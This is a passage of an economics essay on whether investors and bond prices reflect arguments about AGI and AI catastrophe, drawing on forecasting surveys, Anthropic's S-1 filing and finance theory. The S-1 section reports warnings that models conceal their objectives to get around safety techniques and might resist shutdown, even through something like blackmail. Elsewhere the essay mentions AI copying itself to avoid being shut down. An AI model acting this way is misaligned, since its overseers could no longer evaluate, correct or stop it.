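A separate panel's forecasts also suggest that economists' caution about growth does not come mainly from underestimating AI. In February 2026, the panel's members considered rapid progress more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

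Many of the economists were also well placed to know the arguments, since 24 of the 69 work on AI and 43 on growth and technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of them raised existential risk from AI when explaining their forecasts, and the summary gives no sign that they were prompted to.

There could still be an information gap about the economics, because the survey described very capable AI without presenting the economic arguments. A respondent could accept the whole rapid scenario without considering that AI researchers might keep improving AI, or working out how that would affect growth over the next twenty years. Karger and colleagues also think the historical data shown in the survey may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

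The AI experts' answers give a rough idea of how large this gap could be. They presumably know the arguments better than most economists, but they expect only 1.8 points more growth than economists do in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid, and half a point more overall. The comparison is imperfect because people who run AI companies often make bolder predictions than this sample did. On this evidence, though, most economists who expect modest growth seem to have thought about powerful AI and concluded that it won't transform the economy quickly.

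### When experts expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel in that comparison and asks panel members new questions about AI every month. The experts who answer include computer scientists, AI company staff, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked when AGI would arrive. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system on sale to customers has to meet two conditions:

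- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it must cost no more than five times as much as paying people to do the same work.

This definition is demanding, because a single occupation that AI can't master is enough to delay AGI. A footnote instead describes AGI as AI that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it is not entirely clear which standard the panelists had in mind.

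The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

The 2050 date excludes the one-in-five chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. With that chance included, the expert figures imply a probability of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s (author's arithmetic). The median Metaculus forecast, which used a different definition of general AI, was 2032. The difference in definitions explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

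Panelists who gave these later dates may still have heard of an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round of questions about AI's effect on AI research, which the institute wrote because some experts think that effect could cause an explosion in capabilities. Anyone who answered that round had at least come across the idea.

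The experts may be underestimating near-term progress. The institute also asked about a METR benchmark that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. This gives the panel a reason to move its AGI dates earlier, although being wrong about one benchmark wouldn't make those dates wrong.

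### A mistake in an earlier question

When the panel began in 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress when asked in 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal uses an example to show why the difference matters.

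Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel will choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The percentage of panelists who choose it may differ from both figures. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

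The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended asking about the panel's future opinion, because that gives a definite answer against which to score forecasts. titotal accepts that some questions should work this way but would also ask people directly what they expect. The 2026 question about AGI has a milder form of the same problem. It asks for a probability, but the event is that most panelists agree AGI exists, and they could agree too late or too soon.

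A commenter on the article also objected that even the "slow" scenario describes fast progress, because it includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Respondents who expected less than that had no lower option, and the wording may have made rapid progress seem more plausible. Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios, so the objection also applies to their 14% figure.

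### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The panel answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median expert's probabilities.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
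|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress.

The probabilities of extinction must be lower than these, because most catastrophes on this scale would leave survivors. Even these probabilities are too small to show up in interest rates. The real yield on a bond that pays out at the end of 2050 would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points (author's arithmetic) if investors were certain that progress would be rapid, agreed with the median expert about the danger and assumed that every such catastrophe would kill everyone.

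Experts differ widely, though. In an earlier project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried specialists put the chance at 20%, while the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. How far specialists' beliefs differ from investors' therefore depends heavily on which specialists one asks.

Wording can also change the answers to questions about unlikely disasters. In a 2023 survey, the institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Comparisons between groups therefore have to use the same question.

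### What the public fears and expects

The institute asked all three groups some of the same questions in spring 2026. The scores for AI's importance use a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
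| Median chance that AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Average expected importance of AI by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The public is less hopeful than the experts about AI's effects, but it also expects less progress and thinks a deadly or very costly accident is much less likely. People can dislike AI, or worry that it will take their jobs or harm their relationships, without expecting it to become very powerful. A poll showing that most people worry about AI would therefore be poor evidence that they expect superintelligence, and one showing that most have heard of superintelligence would be even weaker evidence, because they may know only the word.

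The public is more skeptical on some questions, but in Karger and colleagues' survey, members of the public thought rapid progress was more likely than economists did and expected more growth from it. These respondents had just read detailed descriptions of what AI might do, so their answers may not reflect the beliefs of people who haven't read such descriptions.

The groups have also responded differently to the past year's news. Between the institute's surveys in summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average score for AI's importance rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 (author's arithmetic). Superforecasters are good at following evidence but mostly don't work on AI, so their move towards the experts' view would be expected if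 they had partly lacked information, though the public's view barely changed over the same nine months.

Experts now give an 11% chance that AI will matter as much by 2040 as the rise of humans did, and superforecasters give 8.5%. Both figures are high enough to interest a long-term investor, though the forecasts count abundance and disaster together.

### What the surveys imply about investors

Neither Karger and colleagues nor the institute treated investors as a separate group. The nearest evidence is the financial industry's own forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared their results with nine published forecasts of US growth for 2025–29. Eight of them, including those of Goldman Sachs, Deloitte and the Conference Board, a business research group, were between 1.9% and 2.1%, about half a percentage point below the economists in the survey. An investor who relied on such forecasts would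 expect even less from AI than the economists do.

But these baseline forecasts describe what the forecasters consider most likely. A bank can publish a baseline of 2% while its clients worry about outcomes far from it. The finance experts in the Kent Clark Center's poll could answer its question about the value of companies with many office workers without having any view on takeoff or extinction.

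Asking investors about an AI bubble also wouldn't show whether they have considered that AI might escape human control. An investor may think AI stocks are overpriced because she expects the technology to disappoint, or because she expects it to be extremely capable but thinks competition will leave AI companies with little profit.

A survey of investors would work better with the design that Karger and colleagues used for economists. Researchers could ask investors how likely they think rapid AI progress is, what growth and interest rates they would expect if it happened, and how likely a catastrophe would then be. The answers would separate investors who doubt that AI will improve quickly from those who expect rapid progress but doubt that it would change much.

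If investors agreed with the economists, that would largely explain why bond prices are calm. A 14% chance of one extra percentage point of growth raises expected growth by 0.14 points. That would raise real interest rates by only about 0.07 to 0.14 points, depending on how strongly they respond to growth (author's arithmetic).

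## How to measure whether investors know the arguments

Researchers could look for the arguments in what investors read and write, or ask investors to explain them. They could also present the arguments to investors and see whether their forecasts change, or check whether prices move when an old argument reaches a new audience. Asking investors how likely they think rapid AI progress is would show how far they differ from specialists, but not whether they have heard the specialists' reasons.

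### Counting mentions in filings, calls and analysts' notes

The cheapest method is to count how often terms such as "superintelligence", "loss of control" and "recursive self-improvement" appear in annual reports, transcripts of earnings calls and analysts' notes. Researchers then have to read a sample of the matches, because some terms have other meanings, and most matches for "takeoff" will be about airlines. They can also separate passages that only mention a danger from those that explain why it might arise. By doing the same for specialist writing, they can see how many years an idea takes to reach finance.

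*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of companies that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in the 2024 filings, though many of the warnings were generic or didn't say what the company was doing about the risk.

Companies had other reasons to add the warnings, so the tenfold rise may not reflect rapid learning. The SEC had repeatedly told them to describe AI risks more accurately, and companies that made misleading claims about AI had faced enforcement and lawsuits. The 43% figure covers AI risks in general, so it doesn't show how many companies mentioned losing control of AI.

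Annual reports show what companies tell investors, rather than what investors know. Earnings calls are more useful because analysts ask their own questions. If analysts regularly asked Microsoft or Alphabet how self-improving AI would affect its plans, they would clearly have heard of the idea. Analysts' notes and fund managers' letters to clients are better still, but many go only to paying customers. Even these can understate what investors know, since an analyst who takes the risk of extinction seriously has little reason to mention it in a note about next year's profits.

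### The warnings in Anthropic's share offering

People who bought shares in Anthropic's November offering had access to an unusually long account of the dangers. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must submit before first selling shares to the public. Its risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The section runs to more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, and would take nearly five hours to read at 250 words a minute (author's arithmetic).

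Press reports, including Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and CBS News, quote or describe several steps of the argument for losing control:

- Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code, and increasingly do its research, including research on safety.
- AI could advance too fast for Anthropic to evaluate new models and make them safe.
- Models could pass on flaws to their successors, and Anthropic might struggle to detect them.
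- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic may therefore become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- Future models might resist being shut down, even by something resembling blackmail.

A patient reader could put together much of the case from these passages, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic's managers believe it, let alone that its shareholders do. A company may be sued if it leaves out a risk that later comes true, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Before the filing appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a mock version saying the company could not guarantee that its products wouldn't bring down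 civilization.

A company that wants to sell shares also has a reason to sound calm. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Anthropic's staff have been blunter elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. According to The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. None of the warnings the press quoted from the filing includes a probability.

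OpenAI's version is still private. The company announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It doesn't have to publish the section on risks until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Once that section is public, comparing the two documents should show which warnings are particular to Anthropic and which any AI company would include.

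### Asking investors to explain the arguments

Investors can read a warning without following the reasoning behind it. Researchers can test their understanding by asking them to write out the argument as a believer would. Specialists who hold the view then read these texts, mixed with texts by other such specialists, and guess which ones investors wrote. If the specialists can't tell, the investors understand the argument. If they guess correctly 60% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%, reliably detecting that difference would take about 200 independent judgments (author's arithmetic).

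Researchers also need a list of the main arguments to mark answers against. *Why They Disagree* (2025) shows how to make one automatically. It collects the main arguments on each side from what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and identifies the question each debate depends on. The disagreements are mostly about cause and effect and what will happen, rather than morals, so a test can concentrate on what each side expects and why.

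Researchers could ask investors whether the argument for catastrophe requires AI to be conscious and whether it requires a fast takeoff. It requires neither, so these questions would help to identify people who know only the headlines.

Fluent answers can be misleading, because an investor may be able to repeat that AI could seek power without knowing why it would, and anyone who takes the test at home can ask a chatbot. A live interview with follow-up questions reduces both problems but costs more. Judges who hold a view strongly may also reject a fair statement of it because it lacks the usual vocabulary. The texts by real believers show how often judges reject statements from people who share their view.

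### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The closest test of whether information narrows the belief gap is the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise with 22 people who disagreed about existential catastrophe from AI, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 of the worried participants were experts in such fields. These worried experts were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

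For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median hours of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
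| Worried participants | 31 | 25% | 20% |

The difference between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. The skeptics' median moved by 0.02 percentage points, less than a thousandth of the original gap (author's arithmetic). Some of the movement had nothing to do with the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

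The institute had seen similarly little movement in a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many people in that tournament hadn't really encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The 2023 exercise concentrated on AI, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from a lack of engagement or understanding. The journalist Dylan Matthews went further in an article reposted on Ethical Psychology and concluded that differences in access to information did not cause the disagreement.

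That conclusion may hold for these 22 people, but the study doesn't justify applying it to investors. The institute recruited people because they disagreed strongly, which excluded any skeptics whom the arguments had already persuaded. An investor who has never heard the arguments could be easier to persuade than a superforecaster who has heard and rejected them. The study also had only 11 people on each side and no comparison group.

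Opponents who work together rarely convert each other on other subjects either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had collaborated with an opponent said that one or both sides' beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The participants' reasons suggest what might persuade investors. The skeptics gave AI a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave it an 88% chance. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics not until 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

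They said they would respond to demonstrations, such as a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If investors think the same way, incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in should influence them more than essays do. But one demonstration might not change much. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to the METR question by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

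Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. If this is also true of fund managers, their opinions could remain unchanged for years and then shift quickly once a few respected colleagues changed theirs.

### Experiments that give people the arguments

A comparison group lets researchers separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the news. Researchers ask all participants for a forecast, then give the arguments to a random half and something unrelated to the rest. When they ask for a second forecast, any extra change in the group that received the arguments is the effect of the arguments.

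Experiments on conspiracy theories show that evidence can shift even stubborn beliefs. After people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI chatbot that tailored its evidence to their beliefs, they believed the theory substantially less, and the change lasted. People might trust a machine more than a human with political loyalties, so *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tests whether it matters who people think they are talking to. Belief also fell when people thought they were talking to a human, so the evidence itself seems to account for much of the effect.

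An experiment on AI risk could copy this design by having a chatbot answer each investor's own objections, instead of giving everyone the same essay. The effect would probably be smaller, because a chatbot can often use documents to refute a false claim about the past, but not to settle what a superintelligence would do. Some participants should talk to a person, since it would be odd to hear only from an AI model that AI models may be dangerous.

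### How much of the gap information explains

An experiment of this kind makes it possible to estimate the share of the belief gap that comes from missing information:

share = (investors' forecast afterwards − investors' forecast before) ÷ (specialists' forecast − investors' forecast before)

Suppose specialists put the chance of some outcome at 30% and investors put it at 5%. After studying the arguments, investors raise their estimate to 11%. Information then explains (11 − 5) ÷ (30 − 5), or 24%, of the gap. Small changes in the study design can change this figure considerably, as the table shows (author's arithmetic).

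| Change to the example | Share explained |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Investors also hear the best objections and end at 8% | 12% |
| A comparison group that reads nothing about AI moves from 5% to 7% | 16% |
| A broader group of specialists says 15% instead of 30% | 60% |
| Forecasts are weighted by money, and the average ends at 7% | 8% |
| Distances are in log odds instead of percentage points | 41% |

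One-sided material makes information look more important than it is. Specialists know the objections as well as the arguments, so an investor who hears only the arguments does not have the same information as a specialist.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. To reduce this effect, researchers can give a comparison group something equally alarming to read about another subject. They can also have a different organization repeat the questions months later, when participants have less reason to connect them with the experiment.

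The choice of specialists matters too, because their 30% forecast may partly reflect the kind of people who choose that job. If a broader group says 15%, the gap is ten points, and the same six-point move closes 60% of it. If the broader group says 10%, the investors overshoot and the share is 120%, which has no sensible interpretation. Researchers should therefore report the change in points along with the share.

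Weighting forecasts by money can also change the result. Suppose a tenth of the investors manage nine-tenths of the money and move their forecasts only to 6.5%, while everyone else moves to 11.5%. The average forecast across investors is still 11%, but the average weighted by money is 7%.

The last row uses log odds, which are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p. On this scale, evidence of a given strength moves everyone by the same distance, whatever they believed before. A move from 5% to 11% covers more of the distance to 30% in log odds than in percentage points, because it more than doubles the probability. Log odds are better for judging how persuasive the arguments are, but percentage points are better for asset prices, because a bond loses value in proportion to the chance that its payment becomes worthless. The skeptics in the institute's exercise covered only 0.08%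 of the distance to the worried group in percentage points and about 3% in log odds.

A single probability can also hide what a person has learned. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. Someone might reasonably say 1/6 when asked how confident she is that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could. If she then finds out that those three sides are blank, she has learned a lot, but her first answer is still 1/6.

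Investors should therefore give a range as well as a best guess. If an investor's range narrows from 0–40% to 3–8% while her best guess stays at 5%, the arguments have affected her, even though the formula gives a share of zero.

### Prices when an old argument reaches new people

Researchers can use prices to test whether investors know an argument, without relying on what people say. They pick dates on which the argument reached a wide new audience without any new facts, and check whether prices moved in the direction it implies. If the investors who set prices had already taken the argument into account, prices should have moved little. Shares in the biotechnology company EntreMed once soared on old news, and the fall in software shares after Citrini's story may be a more recent example.

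Market reactions to old arguments are hard to interpret because the arguments usually appear alongside new information. Amodei's September essay repeated familiar warnings, but its call for a slowdown was new and mattered for profits. Traders who already knew an argument may also sell when it reaches the front page, because they expect others to panic.

Anthropic's own share sale shows how little one can learn from a price. After publishing its warnings, the company enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and set the price at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The shares ended their first day at just over $97, while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

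The warnings evidently didn't scare off buyers, but the buyers could still have believed them. If they paid $83 because they accepted Amodei's upper figure of 25% and thought the shares would be worthless in that case, they would have paid about $111 without that fear (author's arithmetic). Early analyst figures ranged from a fair value of $92 to a two-year target of $155, so nobody could distinguish a discount of that size from ordinary disagreement about the business. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds wouldn't reveal the fear either because, as thezvi points out, both perform identically if AI kills everyone.

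Long-term government bonds would give a cleaner test, but researchers would need to study many bursts of publicity. If one burst raised investors' estimate of the chance of extinction within thirty years from 2% to 4%, the thirty-year yield would rise by about 7 basis points. Yields often move that much in a day for other reasons. If they typically move by 6 basis points a day, researchers would need about six bursts of that size to detect the effect reliably. If each burst raised the estimate only from 2% to 2.5%, they would need about a hundred (author's arithmetic). They should also repeat Andrews and Farboodi's comparison of Treasuries with TIPS, to rule out news about inflation as the cause.

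If prices didn't move, any of the three explanations of a calm price could still be right.

### A study of professional investors

Researchers could combine interviews, an experiment and data on real portfolios in one study of people who manage large sums. It might go as follows:

1. Recruit 300 managers of pension funds, insurers' portfolios, bond funds and hedge funds, and record how much money each controls.
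2. Ask for their probabilities of rapid AI progress, explosive growth and human extinction by several dates, with ranges. Also ask what they think real interest rates would do in each case.
3. In a recorded interview, ask them to explain the arguments for an intelligence explosion and for loss of control. Specialists mark the transcripts without knowing who is speaking.
4. Assign the managers at random to three groups of 100. One group hears the specialists' case, another hears the case and the best objections, and the third hears about the dangers of government debt. Each session lasts two hours and leaves time for questions.
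5. Ask for the forecasts again the same day, and once more three months later through a different organization.
6. With the managers' permission, compare their holdings of long-term bonds before and after.

If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points, groups of 100 would be large enough to detect a six-point difference in the average forecast. A three-point difference would require about 400 people in each group. If only 3% of those invited took part, as in Karger and colleagues' survey, researchers would have to invite 10,000 managers to recruit 300. Paying 300 people $300 an hour for four hours would cost $360,000 (author's arithmetic). A research foundation could afford that, but the hourly rate may not tempt someone who runs a large fund. Large employers might persuade more of their staff to take part.

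Weighting the answers by how much money each participant controls would make the results less precise. If a tenth of the participants control nine-tenths of the money, a weighted average of 100 people's answers is about as precise as a simple average of 12 (author's arithmetic). It would be better to recruit the largest managers first and aim for a high response rate among them.

Changes in how managers invest their clients' money would help check participants' answers, although rules on what a fund may hold could prevent some managers from acting on a new belief. Offering participants a choice between money now and more money in ten years would be a poor check because, as in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, their decision would depend mainly on market interest rates.

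The interviews would help explain the changes in forecasts. Some managers may be unable to explain the arguments at first and still keep the same forecasts after hearing them, which would mean that ignorance was not keeping their forecasts low.

Some managers might raise their forecasts without changing their portfolios. They may see no way to profit from their new beliefs, or they may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Asking these managers which trades they considered, and why they decided against them, would help show which explanation is correct.

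## Whether informed traders bring specialist knowledge into prices

Prices can reflect an argument that most investors have never heard, as long as the few who have heard it trade on it with enough money. Someone who expects AI to lower the price of thirty-year bonds can borrow some, sell them, and buy them back once they are cheaper. This is called selling short, and it pushes the price down. Specialists' knowledge could therefore affect bond prices without anyone persuading pension funds. Three well-known papers explain why traders may not move prices far enough to reflect what they know.

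### What it is worth to be better informed

If prices already reflected all the information traders could gather, nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would then have no information to reflect. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) built a model around this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

In the model, a share's payoff has one part that a trader can learn by paying for research and another that nobody can know in advance. Traders who pay buy more when they find good news, which raises the price. Everyone else watches the price and guesses what the informed traders have found. The guess is imperfect because the price also moves when the supply of shares changes at random. Traders go on paying for research until those who pay are no better off than those who don't. At that point

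share of the research that the price reveals = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n

Here c is the cost of the research, a is the trader's aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the part she can learn divided by the variance of the part she can't. The price reveals everything only if research is free. If n is smaller than e^(2ac) − 1, research isn't worth its cost to anyone and the price reveals nothing.

Random trading does not change how much prices reveal of what informed traders know. On its own, it would make their knowledge harder to infer from prices, but this makes research more profitable, and just enough extra traders pay for research to cancel the effect.

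The arguments about AI are free to read and take a few weeks to study properly, so the cost looks trivial for a large fund. But the value of the research depends heavily on how soon other investors will come to agree. Suppose a fund with $1 billion could find out whether thirty-year bonds are fairly priced or 10% too expensive, and thinks the two equally likely. Suppose also that γ = 2 and that yields move by 6 basis points on a typical day, which makes the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond (one that makes a single payment at the end) move by about 28% in a typical year. If nobody else has done the research, its value to the fund is roughly as follows (author's arithmetic):

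- If the market is certain to correct any mistake within a year, the research is worth up to $8 million.
- If the chance of a correction within the year is 5%, it is worth about $20,000.

A manager who judges her trades by their results over a year therefore has little reason to look into superintelligence, even if she suspects the arguments may have merit. The model explains less about specialists, who have already learned the arguments for other reasons and need no further effort to do so. But most specialists don't have a billion dollars, so they would have to trade with other people's money.

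### Traders who use other people's money

Clients often can't judge a trade, so they judge the manager by recent returns. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) show in *The Limits of Arbitrage* how this can drive a manager out of a trade that is certain to succeed. In their example, pessimistic traders have pushed an asset's price below its value of $1, but it will sell for $1 in the end.

1. Managers who know the true value invest all the money they have, 20 cents for every $1 of the asset. The price settles at 90 cents, so they expect to gain 11%.
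2. The pessimism gets worse before it lifts. The managers lose money, and some clients withdraw what is left of theirs. The funds shrink by 18%.
3. To pay the clients, the managers sell about 4% of their holdings. The price drops to 76 cents. It would have been 80 cents if clients had made up the losses instead.
4. Anyone who buys now will gain 31%, but the people who know this are selling.

The clients may be acting sensibly, since they can't tell bad luck from bad judgment. Managers know this could happen. In the example, if managers think the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%, they hold back some cash from the start, and the price stays further from $1.

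Shleifer and Vishny think something similar happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Funds that looked for cheap stocks bought heavily as prices fell, lost most of their clients' money when prices kept falling, and had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds no longer existed.

Someone who sells long-term bonds short faces the same danger. If the yield on a thirty-year real zero-coupon bond fell by one point, she would lose about 35% at once (author's arithmetic). Few clients would accept that loss because the trade should work out by the 2040s.

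Professional traders like bonds because they can compare two nearly identical ones and be fairly sure which is overpriced. This doesn't help with extinction risk, which reduces the value of every bond with the same payment date by the same proportion. To trade on extinction risk, they have to bet on the level of interest rates, which also depends on inflation, deficits and the Federal Reserve.

This obstacle has limits, since some people invest their own money and can wait. Shleifer and Vishny also say their theory fits new and difficult opportunities better than well-known ones, because clients become more patient with a strategy once they understand it. If so, trading on the arguments about AI should become easier as more people learn them.

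### Arguments that few investors know

Most investors own only a tiny fraction of the securities they could buy. Merton (1987), in *A Simple Model of Capital Market Equilibrium with Incomplete Information*, assumes that they buy only the ones they know about. If few people know about a company, each of them has to own a lot of it, and they want a higher return for taking that risk:

extra yearly return = risk aversion × variance of the company's own returns × its share of the market × (1 − q) ÷ q

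where q is the fraction of investors who know about the company. Merton gives the example of a $200 million company in a $2 trillion market, with 22,500 shareholders out of 45 million investors. With a risk aversion of 2 and a variance of 0.08, its shares have to return about 3.2 percentage points more each year than they would if everyone knew about it.

The formula doesn't apply to government bonds. Every investor knows they exist, and in Merton's model ignorance of a security always makes it too cheap, whereas the arguments about AI imply that long-term bonds are too expensive. The beginning of his paper is more relevant, because there he explains why a profitable finding can sit in a scientific journal for years without affecting prices. An investor has to hear about it, decide whether the pattern will continue, and work out whether the profit would cover the cost of trading on it. A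 professional then has to convince clients and satisfy the rules on prudent investment. Some trades also need a market that nobody has created yet. Merton points out that six years after the first study to report unusually high returns on small companies' shares, finance professors still couldn't agree whether the effect existed.

Chow and colleagues published their essay in January 2023. If Merton is right about how slowly information spreads among investors, most bond traders could easily still be unfamiliar with the idea that AI should raise interest rates.

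The few investors with specialist knowledge may have too little money to move prices much. Suppose investors with 1% of the money believe there is a 10% chance of human extinction within thirty years, and the rest have never considered it. If bond prices reflect the average belief weighted by money, the price of a thirty-year bond falls by 0.1% and its yield rises by about 0.003 percentage points (author's arithmetic). The worried investors could have a larger effect by betting with borrowed money, but they would then be more likely to go bankrupt before other investors agreed with them.

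### The lithium in the hydrogen bomb

Share prices have sometimes reflected information before it became public. In the early 1950s, the US government kept secret its use of lithium as fuel for the hydrogen bomb. Armen Alchian, an economist at the research organization RAND, tried to identify the fuel from the share prices of companies that produced the possible metals. The teaching page *Event studies* quotes his 1996 recollection that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose from about $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. In January he circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and two days later RAND told him to withdraw it.

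The accounts differ on the size and timing of the rise. Alchian said in another recollection, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Alchian discovers classified nuclear data in 1954 using stock prices* (2020), that the shares went from $2 to around $10, starting around October. Chow and colleagues, who use the case to argue that markets can be eerily good at forecasting, give a rise of 461% and place it after the public announcement of the tests in 1954. Alchian remembered the rise coming before the test, which would be more impressive because investors couldn't have been reacting to news of the explosion.

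Later research supports Alchian. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, analysed the prices that Alchian could have read in newspapers in late 1953 and found that his result holds up under more rigorous methods, although it depends somewhat on the period used to define normal returns. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the study for the series of nuclear tests that began on 1 March 1954. According to *Explosive returns*, Newhard found that prices in early 1954 were consistent with Alchian's conclusion, and that growing demand for lithium justified the later rise in the shares.

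The market was early in this case, probably because some people had noticed unusually large orders for lithium. They didn't need to know anything about bombs to buy shares in a company that was about to earn more and be proved right within months. AI investors can similarly learn from orders for chips and electricity, so the case is a good reason to expect share prices to reflect the near-term growth of the AI industry. It is a poor guide to how well markets foresee extinction or an intelligence explosion, because investors won't see signs of either in companies' orders years in advance.

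People also retell the story because the market was right. Nobody has counted the secrets that share prices failed to reveal.

### Findings and warnings that investors overlooked

Huberman and Regev studied the case of EntreMed, whose shares soared in 1998 after a newspaper reported findings that scientists had already published. The market reacted late, since anyone could have read the findings earlier. This delay is consistent with Merton's work, and it suggests that the arguments about AI could also be public for years without affecting prices.

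The EntreMed story was much easier to trade on, though. Investors who liked what they read could buy the shares as soon as the stock market next opened, and they all had the same company in mind. Someone who reads about superintelligence has to work out for herself that it might affect government bonds, and in which direction. The jump in EntreMed's share price also doesn't prove that the earlier price was too low, because excited readers may have paid too much.

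Critics of market efficiency also often argue that in early 2020, people who followed the new coronavirus closely could see a pandemic coming well before share prices fell. If so, the market was late again, but by weeks rather than years. A pandemic should have been far easier to foresee than a catastrophe caused by AI, because there had been many before, prominent people had warned about the next one, and anyone could follow daily case counts.

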